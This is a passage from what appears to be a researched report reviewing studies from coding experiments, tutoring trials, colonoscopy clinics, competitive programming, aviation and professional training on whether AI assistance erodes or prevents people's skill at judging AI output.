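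The quiz tested whether people understood the library's concepts, could read code that used it, and could work out why code failed. The gap was largest on debugging, which is the closest of the three skills to catching an AI system's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the overall result.

They suggest that the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for the developers with AI. Many errors were typing mistakes from which developers learned little, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation and never telling the program to wait for it. The group without AI ran into far more of these, and had to learn how the library worked to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's view of how plant operators learn. But the experiment did not vary the number of errors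 separately from access to AI, so it did not test the explanation directly.

### How the AI users differed

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
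| Had it find or check for mistakes repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The developers who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and, like that group, ran into many errors. Those who had the AI do the debugging scored lowest. If relying on AI for debugging caused the low scores, handing over the checking did more harm than handing over the writing, which would be a concern for anyone training reviewers.

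How the developers used the assistant may not have caused the differences in their scores. They chose how to use it, and those who understood least may have needed the most help with debugging. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that effort alone isn't enough to build skill.

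The retyping also affects the finding about speed. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a response to the study, the software engineer Goedecke calculates that AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent their time retyping. Goedecke accepts that AI users learned less from each task but argues that they might learn as much overall by doing more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would have to do a third more tasks to break even. Saving a quarter of the time on each task would allow that, but the AI group saved an average of only two minutes out of 25, enough for about 9% more tasks. The argument also assumes that several shallow encounters teach as much as one deep one, which Goedecke doubts.

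Goedecke also complains that GPT-4o was already an old model, which is a fair objection to the timing results. It is less clear that a better assistant would have helped people learn, because it might have left them even fewer errors to solve. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write whole programs with little human involvement to harm learning more, although they did not test any.

The small sample and the immediate quiz are more serious limits. The gap in quiz scores was even larger in a 20-person pilot, which gives the main result some support. But Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after an hour-long exercise may not predict skill a year later.

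### Answers and hints

Most of the developers who scored well had asked the AI to explain things. An experimenter can encourage this by having the AI give hints instead of answers.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Fan, students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took alone. A second group used the same model, instructed to give hints designed by teachers. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower.

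Students who used the hint version more than doubled their practice scores, but with no reported gain on the exam. This is usually presented as good news, and it was compared with the ordinary tutor's result. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tutors worked very well. Fan also cautions that failing to detect a loss does not prove there was none.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems with or without an assistant built on GPT-5, which had the solutions in advance and would give them to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

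| Experiment | Solved afterwards, practised without AI | Solved afterwards, practised with AI | Skipped afterwards, practised without AI | Skipped afterwards, practised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2: fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3: reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. They excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained among the AI users. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone without AI beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

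These people may also not have lost any skill. They were adults doing school arithmetic, their pay did not depend on their answers, and they had just lost a helpful tool. Some may have known how to do the problems and not bothered. Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence as well as ability. A reviewer who gives up easily is still a problem, since someone has to keep looking for the second line of court decisions after the first search finds nothing. But a drop in willingness to try, measured within minutes, is weaker evidence of never-skilling than a failure to learn something new.

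In the second experiment, participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised without AI. Again, participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

### After days and weeks

A loss of skill matters more to a profession if it lasts. Among the experiments that found a loss, Barcaui (2025) tested after the longest delay, giving 120 undergraduates a surprise test after 45 days. Fan reports that students who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

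Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested a shorter delay. They gave Australian computer science students three introductory problems in the programming language C and analyzed the results of 55 of them. Some students had ChatGPT, and the others had Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming, compared with 69% for the Google group. Both groups then answered questions about the work from memory, and the ChatGPT group scored 41%, compared with 53% for the Google group. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

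After two days, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the group without AI. This is a problem if the code breaks and a student has to explain it. But the questions covered both general programming concepts and details of each student's own solutions, and people would be expected to remember less of what they did not write. The students also did not have to write or check a new program. The AI group spent about 16 minutes on the problems, compared with about 24 for the other group, so the result may partly reflect less time with the material.

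Another experiment found no loss of accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five logical clues. During a 20-minute middle phase, two groups could spend a few points to have a simulated AI reveal where one object went. The AI was always right. One group had to spend nearly twice as many points per reveal as the other, and a third group had no AI help.

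In the final phase, without AI, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The group that had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group offered expensive help and 92 for the group offered none. The loss may have been small because revealing one object still left people with a puzzle to solve, whereas the assistants in the other experiments would give the entire answer. About 40% of those who could buy help never did, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

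Wu and colleagues then looked at the share of their time people spent working alone before asking for help. People who spent a larger share alone improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers controlled for starting ability and time spent alone, so asking often may do little harm if people think first. However, people who like puzzles would probably both work alone longer and improve more.

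### When AI access improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from Shen and Tamkin. They brought 211 American undergraduates into a supervised computer lab and gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI system. All of them then took a short test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

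Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. That is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, about the average for human tutoring programmes. A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and their new essays were somewhat better. The later results are less certain, since chance alone would produce a test difference that large about 7% of the time.

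Cheating may also have inflated the first result, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes excluded those who admitted to it, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating there cannot explain the gain that remained after a week.

Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so time doesn't complicate the comparison as it did in the experiment with the C programmers. The AI group spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes note that the equal time also limits their findings, because students outside a lab may use AI to finish sooner and then do something else.

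These students gained while the developers learning Trio lost, even though both experiments supplied GPT-4o and allowed 35 minutes. The instructions and rewards differed. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told developers to work as fast as they could, although the developers knew a quiz was coming. The participants also used AI differently. Among the students who used it, 61% used it only to help them with the work, chiefly by explaining concepts, and 9% used it only to do the work for them. Half of the developers whom Shen and Tamkin sorted into groups relied on AI for most of the coding or debugging.

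The tests also measured different kinds of learning. A good explanation can give a student most of what they need to answer questions about carbon capture, but it may not teach someone to find a fault in a program. Reviewing an AI's work requires both kinds. A doctor could learn from an AI system that iron staining on the brain's surface suggests diseased vessels and still have no practice weighing that sign against a high stroke score.

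The students' gain is real, but a junior employee with many cases and a deadline probably has more in common with the developers than with the students. That is a reason to worry about workplaces.

Other experiments support this result. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 in which learners practised with AI and took a test without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments covered mathematics, programming, languages, medicine and other subjects. This average is evidence against the claim that learning with AI generally makes people worse at working alone. The gain may be partly due to many such studies using specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, which would strengthen the case that the kind of help matters.

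Complete beginners can also use AI without learning less. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. Half could use OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, to generate code. On two tests without Codex, given a week apart, these children did at least as well as those who had learned without it. However, after each of the 45 code-writing tasks, every child had to modify the code by hand. This may have kept the Codex group from learning less, since it is difficult to change code without understanding some of it.

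The result closest to professional judgment comes from a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues. Contractor and Reyes report that using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes a design in which lawyers did the same tasks twice, three months apart, and raters judged the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The juniors' lack of improvement is not a loss of skill, but if seniors learn from AI drafts because they can tell which parts are good, the people who most need to learn may learn the least from them.

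### What the experimenters could and could not randomise

Nearly every study here fits the idea that AI helps people who use it to understand and harms people who use it to avoid thinking, but Fan points out a weakness in the evidence. Experimenters can randomly assign the kind of help an AI system offers, but they can less easily assign how people use it. A student given hints can click through them without thinking, and a student given a complete answer can check every step.

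Fan found three experiments that randomised the kind of help people received and none that randomised how much of the thinking they did. One of the three was Bastani's. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. In the third, Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students given direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect. This suggests that a beginner may not know what to do with a hint, though revising an assignment isn't the same as learning.

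Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered people towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. One of these used a tutor that withheld answers, and another required students to take notes, which comes close to assigning the extra work outright. Steering did not help in the other two. In one, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results. In the other, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT.

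So there is decent evidence that assistance that gives hints is often safer than assistance that gives answers. Comparisons between people who chose to use AI in different ways are much weaker evidence, as Liu's second fraction experiment shows. Participants who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without access. Neither group had practised with AI, so AI cannot account for the gap. Unless it was chance, the participants who didn't use the assistant were better at fractions or more determined. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, even though all the groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start.

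### From doing the task to judging it

Almost all of these experiments end with people doing a task or answering questions alone, rather than judging an AI system's finished answer. Being able to do the work alone should help people judge an AI's answer, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, but the experiments mostly don't test whether it does. Even the debugging questions about Trio did not include a confident explanation of why the faulty code was supposedly correct.

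*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested judgment. Over a month, 67 people repeatedly decided whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed their decisions with an AI system, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy was 21% higher on average with the AI's help. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Such a decline would be expected if people had come to rely on the AI for judgment. But Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that it is hard to say what caused the decline, because everyone in the study used the AI. People may also have become bored after a month of headlines.

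How an AI system gives advice may affect whether people learn to judge for themselves. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than if someone had only told them whether they were right. Letting doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's may make them defer to it less, but on this evidence it won't necessarily teach them much.

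Trattner proposes that people learn to judge by checking, and that they check less as an assistant comes to seem more reliable. Suppose someone first hears that an assistant has reliability ρ and gives that statement as much weight as k observed verdicts. After seeing n verdicts, of which m were right, they estimate its reliability as:

perceived reliability = (kρ + m) / (k + n)

For example, someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and treats this as if they had already seen ten verdicts, eight of them correct. If the next 20 verdicts are all correct, their estimate rises to (8 + 20) / 30, or about 93%. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes therefore has less effect when the person sees none. According to the theory, the person then checks less and learns less, even if someone else explains the correct answer after every case. People could therefore learn less from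 an assistant that is always right than from one that sometimes makes mistakes.

The theory also predicts that this disadvantage disappears if people cannot complete the task by copying the AI's verdict. Trattner gives the example of asking which change in the evidence would change the conclusion. A hospital could ask a trainee which finding, if different, would reverse the advice to restart a blood thinner.

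So far Trattner has tested the model only in simulations. The model also assumes that each case has a clear rule, such as checking whether the people in a trial resemble the people a claim is about. It does not yet cover how someone recognises which rule applies when the cues conflict.

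## What working clinics, cockpits and programming contests show

Most of the learning experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and little depended on how well participants did. Clinics, airlines and programming contests have records covering months or years of real work. But the people in those records were rarely assigned at random to learn with or without AI, so a difference between two groups may have a cause other than AI.

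### Experienced doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on they used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

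All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The study therefore shows at most that experienced doctors lost skills, not that new doctors fail to develop them.

The drop may also have other causes. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the expected detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

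Rates fell the most at the two clinics where they had been highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because more ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall.

In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was a higher rate than without it in the same months, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it in the earlier period. This makes the result harder to interpret. The drop could be chance. If it is real, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether or not the AI was on. Data on how long the doctors spent looking might have helped to separate these explanations, but Budzyń and colleagues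 had none. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a "signal", its term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the AI on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on it made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. That kind of lapse might pass if they stopped using the AI altogether.

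*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of them were relatively inexperienced, having previously performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

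| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Their average was still higher in the last phase than at the start, mainly because the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost none of the gain remained. They found no lasting change in either group.

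The estimate for the less experienced doctors ranges from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about seven, so the trial could have missed a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. By the last phase, these doctors were on average almost two years into the study, and improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden some loss. They had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had not learned with AI from the start.

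*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who had high rates beforehand maintained them, and the others' rates did not change significantly. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study excluded examinations by novices.

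Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the deskilling effect. On current evidence, experienced doctors who regularly use AI may become somewhat worse at working without it, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

### Doctors who trained with AI

A small study from Kraków, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing never-skilling directly. It looked at six doctors who had recently learned colonoscopy, three with the same AI system that the four Polish clinics used and three without AI. Their training included at least 500 supervised procedures. The study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed after training, all without AI.

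The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions, which are flatter, in 12.5% compared with 7.1%. Never-skilling would have made their detection rates lower than the others'.

The kind of help the system gives may explain this result. It draws a box around a suspicious spot, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, bring the whole bowel wall into view and decide whether the spot is a polyp. Many of the boxes are false alarms, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that checking them taught the trainees to look carefully. The AI-trained doctors spent about a minute longer looking, although this figure was missing for 38% of examinations. A box is closer to a hint than to an answer, so the result fits the experiments in which hints did less harm than answers.

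The study effectively compares three doctors with three others, so its result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look. Trainees vary widely in how often they find adenomas, with rates from 14% to 36% in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. A single doctor whose rate was 16 points above the rest would be enough to produce the whole gap. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to train with or without AI, they may have had different mentors, and there was no record of how well they did during training.

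Most of the larger trials of trainees compare people using AI with people not using it, so they cannot show what trainees can do once the AI is off. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes one such trial, in which trainees using AI had a detection rate 13 points higher than trainees without it, with the largest relative gain among beginners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools trials of this kind.

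In the radiology study *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight Italian residents score chest X-rays for the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia, with and without AI. With AI, the residents made smaller errors and agreed with one another more. They also showed some ability to resist the AI's larger errors, which is encouraging for people who review AI output. Despite its title, the study did not test how well the residents read X-rays alone after a period of learning with the system.

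Looking for polyps also offers good conditions for learning. A pathologist examines the tissue a doctor removes and reports whether it was an adenoma, so trainees get reliable feedback on what they find, though not on what they miss. A doctor deciding whether to restart a blood thinner after a brain bleed gets less clear feedback.

### A year of supervised AI use

Reasoning about a diagnosis is closer to the reviewer's job than spotting a polyp is. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students in China through 12 months of hospital rotations. Senior doctors supervised the students as they used AI that helped interpret scans and AI that drew on patients' records. At the start, after six months and after a year, the students answered questionnaires about how much they took part in AI-assisted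 diagnosis, how well they understood AI and how critically they thought about medical problems.

Students who were more involved with AI at the start reported more critical thinking a year later, even after Yang and colleagues controlled for their initial self-reported critical thinking. A student one standard deviation higher in AI involvement was later about 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking. The association was stronger among students who mainly wanted to master the subject and weaker among those who mainly wanted to perform well.

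Yang and colleagues propose that working with AI teaches students how it goes wrong, which helps them question it. They attribute 38% of the association between working with AI and questioning it to this route, but their reported associations, 0.095 directly and 0.142 through understanding of AI, would put the share at 60%.

A more serious problem is that the students rated themselves, as the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* notes. A year of working with AI might make students feel more critical without helping them catch more errors. In Teng's trial, misleading explanations raised students' confidence about as much as correct ones did. Finding out whether the students had become better reviewers would have required showing them wrong AI diagnoses and counting how many they rejected.

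The study also had no group that didn't use AI. It compared heavier users with lighter ones, and keen students may both use AI more and learn more. The data contain a hint of this, since students who rated their critical thinking higher at the start later used AI slightly more.

The students were also supervised, which further limits what we can infer from the study. When a student and an AI system disagree, a senior doctor can tell the student which of them was wrong. Beginners need that feedback most, and the students might have gained as much from it without the AI. Yang and colleagues think unsupervised use is unlikely to have the same effect. The supervisors had presumably learned medicine before AI was common, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when supervisors have learned with AI too.

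### Programmers who replace practice and programmers who add to it

Unlike these medical studies, competitive programming has years of practice records linked to tests that ban AI. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025.

Some of these users also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is for individuals. Contestants normally compete in these finals in person, under supervision and without AI. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, and the site had no rule against AI until September 2024 and has not enforced the rule since.

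Yao had no record of who used AI, so he inferred it from how people practised. A programmer working without AI usually submits a program, sees it fail, then fixes and resubmits it. A programmer who submits AI-written code is more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but may be slow to repair the code when it fails. Yao combined three signs of AI use into a score: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved problem, and retrying less often within half an hour of a failure.

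Among users who had not reached either final, those who practised in a more AI-like way after ChatGPT's release improved less. A score for AI-like practice one standard deviation higher was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300. The association was strongest among people who started competing after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, and close to zero among those who started before 2019. Among finalists, the association was small and could easily have been due to chance.

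At the ICPC finals, the pattern seemed to reverse. Among contestants who started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like style were on teams that did slightly better. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others keep practicing and use AI to add to it. Their Codeforces records may look the same, but people in the first group are unlikely to get through qualifying rounds that ban AI, so the finalists would mostly come from the second. The first group would then be a case of never-skilling, while the second would be learning faster.

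But Yao did not observe which users did which, and infers the contrast from who reached the finals. Finalists also tend to have coaches and teammates, which could explain why their practice style mattered less. The score also may not measure AI use. The change in practice style did not clearly begin with the release of Copilot or ChatGPT, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first attempt.

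The results are fragile. When Yao included less active users, a more AI-like style was associated with smaller gains among finalists too. The ICPC result depends on 67 people from the AI era, who were scored in teams of three, and it could plausibly be due to chance. Codeforces ratings may also partly reflect how well people use AI during contests, since the contests are unsupervised.

The idea still deserves attention because it would explain why average effects are often small. It also fits a detail Yao mentions from the patent-lawyer experiment. In later unaided work, junior lawyers who had used the AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them scored either poorly or well. If AI helps some juniors learn and stops others from learning, clients of the second group could be poorly served even when the average effect is near zero. Testing juniors without AI could identify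 those who lack the skill, but it would not teach them.

Other evidence that Yao cites is also mixed. Call centre workers who had used an AI assistant were still faster during outages than they had been before they first used it. In hospital emergency departments, adopting a tool that made recommendations was associated with slower learning from experience. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, with most of the gain among weaker players. But a chess computer acts as the opponent, so players still have to think of every move themselves.

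Competitive programmers also write solutions to problems with definite answers. Even a clear result about them wouldn't show how well they could judge someone else's program, let alone advice in a case where experts disagree.

### Pilots

Aviation has a much longer record of people supervising automation. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper by doctors and flight-safety specialists, a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who depended on the autopilot and the coloured route on their displays, and who were said to lack the skill and confidence to fly by hand. This describes never-skilling almost exactly, but it is one senior pilot's impression, and older professionals in many fields think this way about younger colleagues. Accident reports, such as the one on Air France 447, cannot show whether the impression is accurate either, because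 they cover only flights that went wrong.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking behind manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally engaged while supervising the automation.

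Reviewing an AI's advice is more like recognising a failed instrument than like steering, so this finding is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on reviewers. But the researchers tested working airline pilots, who had already learned to fly, so the finding is better evidence of deskilling than of never-skilling.

To test never-skilling, researchers would have to compare pilots who began on highly automated aircraft with pilots who began on older ones. A fair comparison would be difficult because the second group would tend to be older and to have flown more. Even a pilot who joins an airline with a modern fleet has normally learned to fly a small aircraft by hand first. A medical student who uses AI from the first year may have no equivalent period of practice without it.

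Pilots also continue to practise. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that pilots are encouraged to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, and that European rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Aviation's record therefore comes from people who supervise automation but also have to keep up their skills, so it may understate the risk for a profession without such rules. The same paper reports that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, so any skill pilots have lost has not stopped flying from becoming safer.

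Overseeing cockpit automation differs most clearly from reviewing AI in how errors come to light. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system beyond its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, while a language model has no comparable limits. Working instruments will show that an aircraft is too low or too slow, but no instrument shows that a recommendation to restart a blood thinner gives too little weight to the risk of another bleed.

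This difference also matters for simulators. An instructor can make an engine fail and know what the pilot should do next. Similarly, an instructor could give a junior doctor the case of the 80-year-old with the brain bleed and check whether the doctor asked about the MRI. But two good instructors might disagree about a patient whose signs were less clear.

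## Interviews, surveys and hiring records on how juniors learn judgment

Airlines make pilots practise in simulators, but in most professions juniors practise through their daily work. A junior lawyer drafts a memo concluding that a contract bars a claim for lost profit, and a partner sends it back asking about decisions that went the other way. After a few such memos, the junior looks for contrary decisions without being told. Later, the junior may see a client lose money because somebody didn't check for them. Anna Sutherland, a partner at the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, describes the traditional method as learning "by repetition through drafting, due diligence and volume work", according to Sports Law Expert's *Study Warns AI Is Disrupting Traditional Training Model for Junior Lawyers* (2026).

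Juniors learn as a by-product of their work, since clients pay for memos and not for training. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) points out that companies almost never fund or manage on-the-job learning. If a tool takes over the work, the learning can disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

### When the expert no longer needs the junior

Beane spent two years studying how surgeons train at 18 American teaching hospitals, observing at five and interviewing at 13. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the trainee has to take part, and gets harder steps as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon sits at a console and can do the whole operation alone. A trainee might operate for less than 15 minutes in a four-hour procedure, and the senior could take back control by tapping a screen. Trainees still finished with a licence to use the robot, though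 Beane estimates that they got ten to twenty times less practice than in open surgery, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2018) reports that only a minority of surgical trainees became competent with the robot. Those who did specialised early and got less general training, rehearsed on simulators and with videos, and operated with little supervision. Some urology trainees got more practice by seeking out departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well and let them do more, but those surgeons were also less able to notice when the robotic work was going wrong. Medical Xpress (2018) describes senior surgeons giving more console time to trainees who could already operate and less to those who were struggling.

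A surgical robot doesn't recommend anything, and much of the skill the juniors lacked was manual. But the mechanism carries over to AI, because an expert with a good enough tool stops needing the junior.

*When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) examines work that is closer to review. Anthony spent two years observing four groups that used financial analysis software at an investment bank. In some groups, juniors ran the software and only seniors interpreted the results. In the others, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors commented on their reasoning.

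All the groups had ways of validating their analyses. But where juniors and seniors had split the work, both trusted the algorithms without understanding them, and the juniors developed less expertise. Where they shared the interpretation, both understood how the algorithms could affect the result. Beane adds that sharing the work revealed that software packages the bankers had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Sharing also slowed the work and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch.

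The seniors' ignorance is as worrying as the juniors', because it suggests that people can gain experience in a profession without learning where its tools go wrong. But the groups weren't randomly assigned, and bankers who were already curious about their software may have been more likely to share the work.

### Software juniors and their mentors

AI may be making junior programmers optional in the same way. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed eight South Korean students and recent graduates and six experienced engineers in March 2026. Most of the engineers now used AI for the small fixes, debugging and documentation they would once have given to a junior. One start-up founder had let many juniors go and saw no effect on productivity, but an engineer at a large company said juniors there did much the same work as before, only with AI. Yu and Moon suggest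 that formal training programmes protect junior work at large companies, but they base this on only that one interview.

The students and engineers described the loss in similar terms. One engineer said that seniors are people who know how work should *not* be done. One student had seen only good examples and didn't know what bad ones looked like. All eight students said they could now get good results without the struggle they used to face. One had presented AI-generated material during an internship that they didn't understand and hadn't had time to check.

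Another student got the same grade in two courses but felt that the machine learning course had taught him the subject, while the deep learning course had mostly taught him to use GPT. The courses had different content, and one student's impression doesn't measure how much he learned in each, so Yu and Moon are too generous in describing this as a comparison under nearly controlled conditions.

These students could compare studying with and without AI, because they had started university before it was common there. One doubted that people who had used AI since school would notice a problem. One of the engineers was more hopeful and thought that children who grow up building things with AI will already be at a senior level. Neither had evidence about such people, who have barely begun to enter the workforce. Yu and Moon also recruited participants through their own networks. Engineers who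 learned by failing may overestimate how necessary failure is.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 Canadian software students through a semester in which teams designed and built a web application. Their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Some students let it make the design decisions, then had it write code they could no longer evaluate. When that code broke, they couldn't repair it, so they relied on the AI even more. They described feeling ashamed, frustrated and detached from their work. Unfamiliar technology, deadlines they didn't control and an expectation that they would use AI pushed them to rely on it, and new employees often face all three pressures.

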